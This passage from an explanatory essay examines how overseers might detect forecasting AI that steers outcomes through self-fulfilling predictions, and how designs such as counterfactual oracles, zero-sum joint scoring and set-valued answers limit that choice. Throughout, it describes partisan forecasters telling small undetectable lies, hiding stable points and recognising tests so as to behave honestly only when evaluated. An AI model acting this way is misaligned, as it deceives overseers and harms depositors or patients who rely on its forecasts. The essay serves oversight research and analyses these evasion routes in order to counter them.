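These difficulties also affect the formal condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, which requires a predictor to treat interchangeable futures alike. They present it as a specification "rather than a practical black-box test". To show that a predictor violates it, an overseer must find interchangeable futures that differ in the outcome being predicted. "The bank fails" and "the bank survives" generally aren't interchangeable, because they differ in prior probability and in what they lead to. A predictor could therefore choose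 failure for every bank without violating any symmetry an overseer could identify.

### Comparing independently trained forecasters

If the neutral probabilities can't come from the forecaster under test, overseers might get them from a second one, trained by other people on other data. But they have to choose their question carefully. Suppose a partisan forecaster has published a 90% chance of a bank run, and overseers ask an honest second forecaster for the chance of a run. The honest forecaster accounts for depositors having read the published forecast, so it also answers 90%. Its answer seems to confirm that the partisan forecaster was only describing the bank.

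Overseers can learn more by asking every forecaster for its full set of conditional forecasts before anyone publishes. Honest forecasters that understand depositors should give nearly the same curve, even if they would have published different figures. If one forecaster's curve has a single stable point at 90% and the others' curves also have one at 10%, overseers know which answers to investigate. This is perhaps the best check on a partisan that lies about figures the newspaper never prints. It works poorly against the smallest lies because honest forecasters could easily differ by six points about how depositors would react to a forecast of 30%.

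The published figures are harder to interpret. Honest forecasters may disagree because they started from different estimates. Score-maximisers that use the same scoring rule and understand depositors in the same way will agree, and for this bank they all publish 100%. Partisans will agree if they want the same outcome. An evaluator therefore can't treat agreement on a figure as a sign of honesty or disagreement as a sign of steering.

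The value of the comparison depends on how independent the forecasters are. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being a partisan, and partisans are equally likely to favour failure or survival. If these chances are independent, the chance that two forecasters are both partisans with the same preference is only one in 800. If both were trained from the same pretrained language model and any preference came from that model, the chance could be as high as one in 20.

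Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors across many training runs from independent random starting points. But if one developer uses the same flawed data in every run, the resulting predictors may all have the same lean, and comparing them won't reveal it.

### Measuring how much a forecaster could change

Overseers who can't determine a forecaster's objective may still be able to limit the damage the forecaster could do. Performative power, the largest average change a firm could cause in people's data, is a useful measure for this. Hardt and colleagues point out that an investigator can estimate it without knowing the firm's objective, how the firm pursues it, or whether it succeeds. The honest forecaster, the score-maximiser and the partisan have the same performative power if they have the same readers and can choose from the same reports.

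If overseers could show that no available forecast changes a bank's chance of failure by more than two percentage points, then a partisan covering 1,000 banks could cause at most 20 extra failures on average. Overseers could then decide whether that risk was acceptable without determining the forecaster's motive.

A firm's power is the largest effect that any of its possible actions could have, so an experiment that tests one action gives only a lower bound. Suppose overseers compare silence with a published forecast of 10%, and find that the chance of a bank run falls from 40% to 10%. They have shown that the newspaper can move the chance by at least 30 points. But a forecast of 100% would raise it from 40% to 94.6%, an increase of 54.6 points. To measure that effect directly, they would have to publish the forecast and cause the bank runs they wanted to prevent.

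Hardt and colleagues derive an empirical lower bound from a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Moving an advertisement from the second position on the page to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, an increase of about 21% over the second-position average of 0.0233. The relative effect is large, but it measures the effect of a search engine's ad placement rather than how people react to a published probability.

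Forecasts can affect real outcomes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites research on the property website Zillow, whose predictions of house prices influence what houses sell for. However, such effects don't show how far a forecaster could move prices if it tried, and we would need to know that to put a limit on the damage it could do.

The advertising bound also assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another person does. This may be reasonable for advertisements but is doubtful for bank runs, because depositors watch one another. If 5% of a bank's depositors saw a high forecast and the rest saw none, the experiment could miss the panic that would follow if everyone saw it.

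An upper bound requires a complete list of what the forecaster can do, and overseers may leave something out. They might test every printed probability but forget the accompanying text, or test both but overlook the forecaster's answer about a large company that owes the bank money, which depositors also read. The forecaster could also affect events by declining to answer, or through an employee who sees a sealed forecast and moves her own savings. A measured limit holds only for the channels that overseers tested, and only while readers trust the forecaster as much as they did during the test.

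A forecaster can have a great deal of power without doing harm. When flood warnings prompt people to evacuate, nobody would want to reduce the forecaster's power. Hardt and colleagues regard measuring power as a way to find situations that deserve further investigation. For telling steering from honest forecasting, the measurement mainly helps overseers decide where to look, so they can save the more demanding tests for questions on which forecasts move outcomes a lot.

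### Can a forecaster recognise a test?

All of these tests are less informative if a forecaster can tell when overseers are testing it. A partisan could then behave honestly during tests and steer at other times.

Current language models can often tell tests from real use, at least when someone asks them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked the model up to five questions about whether it came from a test. They measured success with the AUROC, the same statistic as the AUC for the cancer model. Here it is the chance that a random test record gets a higher "test" rating than a random record of real use.

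The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The trend suggests that later models will do better still.

Suppose a partisan can tell tests from real cases with an AUROC of 0.88, and its ratings of both kinds of record follow bell curves of equal width. It could then classify about 80% of each kind correctly. If it steered whenever a case looked real, it would steer in about 80% of real cases and expose itself in about 20% of tests. If it steered only when it was nearly certain that a case was real, it could limit its exposure to 2% of tests and still steer in about 35% of real cases.

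These figures are illustrative, because Li and colleagues tested the models' ability rather than their conduct. They asked the models directly and treat the results as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. The bound holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The records of real use came from public sources and may differ from what a developer's own customers send. None of the experiments involved forecasters judging whether anyone would read their forecasts.

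Models' ability to recognize when they are being evaluated already affects real evaluations, though. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being under evaluation so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Some tests are easier for the forecaster to recognise than others. If overseers wait until it has reported on a real bank before tossing a coin to decide whether to seal or publish the forecast, it can't tell which case it is in when it reports. An invented bank is easier to spot, because a forecaster with access to the news can check whether the bank exists. Conditional questions are the easiest to recognise, because they are explicitly about announcements that nobody has made.

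An honest forecaster has to take into account whether people will read its forecast, because that affects the outcome. If overseers find that a model's forecast changes when it expects readers, that alone doesn't show anything is wrong. They still have to work out whether an honest forecaster would have made the same change. In most other safety tests, the change in behaviour is itself the problem, as when a model refuses to help with a crime only when it thinks someone is testing it.

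### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internal activity might reveal things that its answers don't show. Heidari and colleagues used this approach to study whether six open-weight models recognize when they are being tested. They recorded each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences within pairs to get a direction in the model's activity, then checked whether this direction also separated ordinary conversations from the questions of an honesty benchmark.

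It did so in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Performance varied a lot between layers and was worse than guessing at some, so an auditor who picked the wrong layer could be misled. The models rarely expressed any such awareness in words, and another model, grading their benchmark outputs, found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. The internal signal also barely predicted which outputs would mention a test. Reading a forecaster's written reasoning is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether it has recognised a test.

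This evidence is about recognising tests, not about preferences between outcomes. To build a similar detector for steering, overseers would need examples of forecasters that steer and forecasters that don't. They could deliberately train forecasters to prefer certain outcomes, but a detector that worked on those might miss a forecaster whose preference arose by accident.

Even if a working detector existed, it might add little. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.7 would correctly classify about 65% of steering forecasters and 65% of honest ones. An alarm would raise the estimated probability of steering from 5% to about 9%. Repeated alarms would help only if the detector's mistakes were independent, which is unlikely if they come from the same feature of the same model.

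Inspection may be more useful when combined with sealed forecasts. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity of four models toward the "evaluator" side during generation, the models generally mentioned tests more often. In principle, overseers could push a forecaster the other way, so that it behaved as if it had real readers, while keeping its forecast sealed. They could then see which stable point it chose without putting any bank at risk.

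No experiment has shown that this method works for forecasts. In the same study, pushing toward the "real user" side had little consistent effect, partly because the models already rarely mentioned tests. Strong pushes damaged some models' output, and one model returned empty answers. Li and colleagues cite other work in which changing a model's awareness of tests altered its safety-related behaviour, so the idea isn't far-fetched. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors of commercial systems often don't have.

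### Which test separates which hypotheses?

| Test | Hypotheses it can separate | Hypotheses it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Seal some forecasts at random and publish the rest | Forecasts that change outcomes, and forecasts that don't; a score-maximiser, and a forecaster that is always overconfident | An honest forecaster, and a careful partisan at the same stable point |
| Ask for forecasts conditional on other announcements | An honest forecaster, and a score-maximiser or partisan that answers truthfully | An honest forecaster, and a partisan that lies slightly about figures nobody prints |
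| Look for a lean across questions with tied scores | A neutral rule with known probabilities, and a strong, consistent preference that overseers named beforehand | A preference, and a biased starting estimate; an honest forecaster, and a partisan that rarely steers |
| Compare the conditional forecasts of independently trained forecasters | An honest forecaster, and a lone partisan that lies substantially about other figures | Honest forecasters, and partisans that share a lean from common training |
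| Measure performative power | Questions on which forecasts have a large effect, and questions on which the tested forecasts have little | Any two motives |
| Inspect the model's internals | So far, only a model's internal activity on tests, and its activity in ordinary use | On current evidence, an honest forecaster, and one with a hidden preference |

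## Can the choice of stable point be taken away from the forecaster?

No test so far reliably separates an honest forecaster from a careful partisan, so several researchers have looked for ways to give the forecaster less choice. Some change the question, the scoring or the form of the answer, while others have something besides the forecaster pick the published figure.

### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

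A forecaster can't steer readers with an answer that they never see. Armstrong and O'Rourke built a design on this fact, which they call the counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers, a random device occasionally erases the answer. Nobody then reads it, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. With I equal to 1 for an erased answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

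R = I × S(answer, outcome).

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the probability of the event in that case. For the newspaper's first bank, whose stable points are 10%, 60% and 90%, that is the 40% chance of a run when nobody reads the forecast. There is exactly one right answer however many stable points the reaction function has, even if it has none, as with the central bank that steps in whenever the newspaper prints 50% or more.

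The drawback appears in a small experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke. They trained a simple neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people did read it, a company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For example, a company that would have earned 6 got a forecast of 6 and then earned 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. Across all 26 companies, a perfect counterfactual forecast typically misses the published outcome by about 4.4.

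Heitzig objects that anyone who reads such an answer knows that its premise, "nobody reads this", is false. In his startup example, the founder has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. If she and her investors see a forecast of 40%, her chance drops to about 31%.

This objection matters less when the reader wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that forecasts of future risks ought to be self-negating. If officials read that a bank has a 40% chance of a run unless somebody acts, and they then prevent the run, the forecast has served its purpose. It is less useful to an investor who wants to know what will happen.

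The design also limits which questions people can ask, because the automated system must be able to score an erased answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning, so readers always get their answer. The operator then has no real erased cases to use as a check.

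A second oracle can bring back the choice of stable point that the design was meant to remove. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to another oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle may then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The same thing can happen by accident if two newspapers each run a counterfactual oracle and erase answers independently. When one newspaper's answer is erased, depositors still read the other's, so each oracle learns to predict the reaction to the other oracle's answer. For the first bank, two such oracles can settle together at 10%, 60% or 90%. The newspapers could prevent this by erasing their answers at the same time.

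Erasure removes the score's incentive to steer, but a partisan forecaster has its own reason to steer. Suppose the newspaper erases one answer in a hundred, and the partisan ranks its reports by expected score plus w times the probability of a run. If the partisan reports 65% instead of 40%, it loses 0.125 under the quadratic rule when the answer is erased, or 0.00125 on average. When the newspaper publishes the answer, the chance of a run is 66% instead of 35.5%. The partisan therefore prefers the false report if w is above about 0.004.

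This partisan does leave evidence, unlike one that publishes a stable forecast. When it forecasts a 65% chance of a run and the forecast is erased, a run follows only 40% of the time. The gap reaches two standard errors after about 15 such cases, which takes about 1,500 forecasts if one in a hundred is erased. More frequent erasures would expose the lie sooner and penalize it more, but they would also leave more readers without an answer.

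The calculation assumes that the forecaster treats the unread case as the designers intended. The forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the extent that they ignore the consequences of their answers. According to the post, this depends on the exact counterfactual, how the model represents it internally, and how multiple oracles interact. The post adds that the counterfactuals that developers have some idea how to implement are less safe than some they don't know how to implement.

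### Scoring forecasters against one another

A hospital usually wants a forecast to help it decide what to do, so it could ask for a separate forecast for each action it might take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecaster that gives a single number and maximizes its score reports exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care and 90% of them die.

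Asking for both conditional forecasts removes the threshold, but the forecaster still has an incentive to influence the hospital's decision. Under the quadratic rule, an accurate forecast scores 0.82 for patients without extra care and 0.68 for patients with it. A forecaster can gain 0.14 by saying that 95% of patients will die with extra care and 90% without it, which persuades the hospital to withhold the care. The hospital never discovers the lie because it never gives the extra care. Hudson cites an earlier proof that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such lies when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the action that looks best.

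Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two forecasters and score each one relative to the others:

forecaster's score = its own ordinary score − the average ordinary score of the others.

Only forecasts for the action taken are scored. The scores add up to zero, so one forecaster can gain only what the others lose. If the hospital withholds care and deaths become easier to predict, every forecaster's ordinary score rises by the same amount, and subtracting the rivals' scores cancels the gain. A forecaster can still gain by being more accurate than its rivals about whatever happens.

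The hospital also needs a rule for combining forecasts that disagree. In Hudson's main version, it considers only the most favourable forecast for each action, then chooses the action with the best one. Suppose one forecaster says 95% will die with extra care and the other truthfully says 20%. The hospital gives the care, 20% die, and the first forecaster loses 1.125 to the second. If both had falsely said 95%, the hospital would have withheld care and both would have scored zero. But either could then have gained 1.125 by switching to the truth, so the shared lie is unstable.

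Hudson proves that if the forecasters all know the true probabilities and care only about their scores, every equilibrium leads to the action the decision-maker would choose with full information. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones of this kind guarantee this result, and concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

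The forecasts must also cover the actions in enough detail. If a diner asks only about restaurants, the forecasters can still influence what she orders. The decision-maker can handle a long list of actions by comparing one half with the other and repeating the process on the half that looks better, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,024 actions.

### The toy experiment

Hudson tested the scheme in a simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences tended to choose the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. Hudson trained the forecasting models so that they got credit for their influence on the decision-maker's choice, the reverse of a stop-gradient.

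With ordinary scoring, the models became the most accurate about the action the decision-maker chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose, then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. The models had learned to steer the decision-maker toward predictable actions. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and the decision-maker ended up significantly better off.

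A second experiment started from models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. One group trained against exact copies of themselves. A second trained against slightly different versions of themselves, which Hudson produced by randomly switching off parts of the same network. A third kept ordinary scoring but no longer got credit for influencing the choice. Training against slightly different versions removed the manipulation faster and more thoroughly than taking away the credit. Training against exact copies worked about as well as taking away the credit, because the two methods adjust the model in nearly the same way.

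The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the number of forecasters and the way of combining forecasts, but every test used the same small artificial environment. The models also had no objective except a high score, so the experiment did not test the remedy on partisan forecasters.

### What competition leaves open

The theorem assumes that every forecaster has the same information. Suppose a rival knows nothing and says 50% for every action, which always scores 0.50. If the hospital averages the two forecasts for each action, an informed forecaster that tells the truth gets 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If it claims that 95% will die with extra care, the hospital withholds the care and the forecaster gets 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. The false claim again gains the full 0.14, because the rival's score stays at 0.50 even when outcomes become more predictable.

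Running the same model twice ensures that both forecasters have the same information, but they will probably also share any hidden preference. Two partisan forecasters with a shared preference for the hospital to withhold care can give the same dishonest forecast and both score zero, so neither exposes the other. Training the forecasters separately makes a shared preference less likely but also makes it harder to give them the same information.

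An honest rival makes it harder for a lone partisan to steer the decision, but how much harder depends on how the decision-maker combines forecasts. Among the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. If doctors average the two forecasts, a partisan that wants them to withhold radiotherapy can predict 0% survival with it and 21% without it. The averages are then 20% and 20.5%, so the doctors withhold it. The partisan's forecast for survival without radiotherapy is off by only one point, which worsens its score by 0.0002. The rival could gain by overstating survival with radiotherapy just enough to make the doctors try it, but only if it expected the partisan's lie.

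If doctors instead use the most favourable forecast for each option, a lower forecast from the partisan cannot override the honest forecast of 40% survival with radiotherapy. To get radiotherapy withheld, the partisan has to claim that more than 40% survive without it. The doctors then withhold it, only 20% survive, and about 15 patients are enough to show that the forecast was wrong. So this rule forces a lone partisan to lie about the action that people will take.

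A bank run has no single decision-maker, since thousands of depositors react separately. Two forecasters can still compete if the newspaper prints the first one's figure and the second reports privately after seeing it. If the first reports p, an honest second forecaster reports f(p), and the first scores −2(p − f(p))². The first no longer has a reason to exaggerate, because a report of 100% would lose to the second forecaster's more accurate 94.6%. But the stable points 10%, 60% and 90% all earn it exactly zero, so it can still choose among them according to whatever preference it has.

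### Answering with a set

In Heitzig's proposal, the oracle reports a set of probabilities for the startup, so it doesn't have to choose among 10%, 80% and 90%. Readers react to the whole set. An obvious requirement is that the set should contain the probability that results from announcing it. But the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet this requirement, and no smaller answer lies inside both, so the oracle would still have to choose. The useless range from 0% to 100% also meets the requirement.

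Heitzig therefore asks for what he calls strong self-consistency. Readers who receive a set may narrow it down, for example by paying attention only to its lower half, and then act as if the narrower set had been the answer. A set C is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result from such readings:

C = { f(C′) : C′ is part of C }.

The set then contains exactly the probabilities that readings of the answer lead to. The empty set, which stands for the oracle saying nothing, is a subset of every set, so every strongly self-consistent set includes the probability that results when the oracle is silent.

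Many sets may qualify, but one of them always lies inside all the others. This follows from a theorem of Knaster and Tarski, which requires only that a larger set allows at least as many readings. Mathematicians call this smallest set the least fixed point, and Heitzig proposes that the oracle report it. The construction starts with the probability under silence, adds the probability that would follow from announcing that figure, then adds the results of announcing any combination of the figures collected so far, and continues in this way. In well-behaved cases, the least fixed point consists of the collected figures and the values they approach. If nobody reacts to the forecast, the process stops at once with a single ordinary probability.

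For the startup, Heitzig assumes that vague answers unsettle the founder and pull her chances toward 40%. The construction starts at 40%. Announcing 40% gives 31%, announcing both figures gives 27%, and the values keep falling. The final set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, although either would come true if announced, because the construction starts at 40% and never crosses the boundary between the two basins of attraction at 80%.

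A second version starts from the probability under silence and every self-fulfilling figure. For the startup, it gives the interval from 10% to 90%. Heitzig calls it even-handed because it treats all the self-fulfilling figures alike. It is also much less informative. If the founder hears "between 10% and 90%", her chance of success is about 41%, almost the same as if the oracle had said nothing.

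The minimal answer is simpler if the oracle may report only intervals. Suppose that a higher forecast never lowers the true probability, and that readers never react to a range more extremely than they would to some single figure in it. The minimal answer is then the interval from the probability if the oracle says nothing to the stable point that repeated correction would reach from there. For the newspaper's first bank, that interval is 10% to 40%.

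This makes the answer very sensitive near a basin boundary. If the chance of a run under silence were 59%, the newspaper would report 10% to 59%, but if it were 61%, the report would be 61% to 90%. The oracle no longer picks a stable point, but it still estimates the chance of a run under silence. A partisan oracle that overstates this chance by two points can turn a reassuring report into an alarming one, and overseers would need about 2,400 sealed forecasts to detect this bias at two standard errors. The even-handed version avoids the jump because its answer is 10% to 90% in both cases.

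Both versions also depend on how people would react to unpublished reports. In Heitzig's design, a network estimates these reactions, and a separate search then computes the set. The network can learn from an ordinary proper scoring rule, but outcomes are observed only for the report that is made. Heitzig lists how to estimate all the other reactions as an open question. A partisan could use this gap to hide the stable point at 10% even from the even-handed rule, by telling the same small lie that it could tell in its conditional forecasts.

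Learning the reactions from data may be impossible when they are strong. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies a related kind of set, a list of possible outcomes that must contain the real one with, say, 90% probability once repeated retraining has settled. When the strength of the influence, L, is below 1, building such a set requires roughly 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as it would without any influence. That factor is about 1.6 for L = 0.2 and 100 for L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee that coverage and still rule out any outcomes. Heitzig's sets contain probabilities rather than outcomes, so the result doesn't refute his proposal, but it concerns the same situations, those in which several stable points can exist.

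### Who steers when a published rule chooses?

In Bengio and colleagues' design, code outside the predictor decides which figure to publish. It first looks for figures that match what the predictor forecasts will happen if they are published. If there are several, it chooses one using audited criteria. If there are none, it can publish a figure that comes as close as possible to coming true.

Bengio and colleagues allow criteria such as calibration on past data and a preference for the figure with the lower predicted probability of harm. If harm means a bank run, the code prints 10% for the first bank. This is also steering, and the preference behind it isn't benign in the narrow sense. But depositors, regulators and the bank can all read that preference and object to it.

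The people who define harm then steer the outcome. Few would object to fewer runs on a sound bank. But if a bank is quietly losing money, a reassuring forecast may keep depositors in place while the losses grow, so the people defining harm have to decide whether a smaller failure now is better than a larger one later. In a close election where forecasts of 8%, 50% and 92% would each come true, any definition of the less harmful result favours a candidate. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of harmful event an important and very difficult normative question, and leave it to people.

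A rule can also avoid mentioning outcomes. The newspaper could commit to start from the chance of failure if it published nothing, then correct that forecast repeatedly, or it could commit to publish Heitzig's set. Heitzig offers his construction as a criterion for this step, though he notes that the code in Bengio and colleagues' design releases a single output rather than a set. Such rules still affect whether a bank fails. Someone who knows roughly where the banks lie can predict which outcomes a rule will favour and argue for it on that basis, so auditors need to examine why the rule was chosen as well as whether the code follows it.

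The rule also has to be computationally feasible. For large models with strong influence, finding the least harmful stable model may not be. Farina and Perdomo's no-regret procedures are practical, but their outcome can depend on chance.

Under a published rule, a partisan predictor no longer makes the final choice, but it still determines which stable points the code can choose from. The deliberate errors described earlier, of at most 6.4 points, hide the stable points at 10% and 60%. A rule that selects for fewer runs then publishes 90% because it is the only one left. Bengio and colleagues rely on their training method to make such predictors rare.

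Competition among forecasters could help. The editors could treat each figure they might print as an action, ask several forecasters what would follow, and use the lowest predicted chance of a run for each figure. If one honest forecaster says that printing 10% leads to runs 10% of the time, a partisan can no longer rule out that figure by claiming 11%. A forecaster that understated the chance of a run would risk the editors printing that figure and seeing the result. Hudson's theorem doesn't cover the added requirement that the printed figure come true, so there is no proof that this combination would work.

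### Comparing the designs

The table uses the first bank, with a 40% chance of a run under silence:

| Design | What readers or editors get | What must be known about reactions | What a partisan could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 40%, though runs then follow 35.5% of the time | Nothing, if erased answers really go unread | Misreport until enough erased answers expose it |
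| Joint scoring of conditional forecasts | A chance of a run for each figure the editors might print | Every forecaster must know the reactions equally well | Tell the same lie as a rival with the same preference |
| Minimal set, intervals only | 10% to 40% | Reactions to silence and to unpublished reports | Misstate the chance under silence near a basin boundary |
| Even-handed set | 10% to 90% | Reactions to unpublished reports | Hide a stable point |
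| Published rule that prefers fewer runs | 10%, and runs follow 10% of the time | Reactions to every figure the rule considers | Hide a stable point |

The counterfactual oracle is the only one of these designs whose answers overseers can check completely against outcomes, and it is most useful for warnings, where readers intend to prevent what it predicts. Joint scoring suits a hospital or a regulator that can list its options and has forecasters with similar information. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw her savings gets the most usable answer from the published rule, but she has to trust the estimates behind it and the people who defined harm. An even-handed set requires less trust, but an answer of "10% to 90%" does little to help her decide. It does show that the bank's future depends largely on what depositors come to believe, which a forecast of 10% or 90% would not show.
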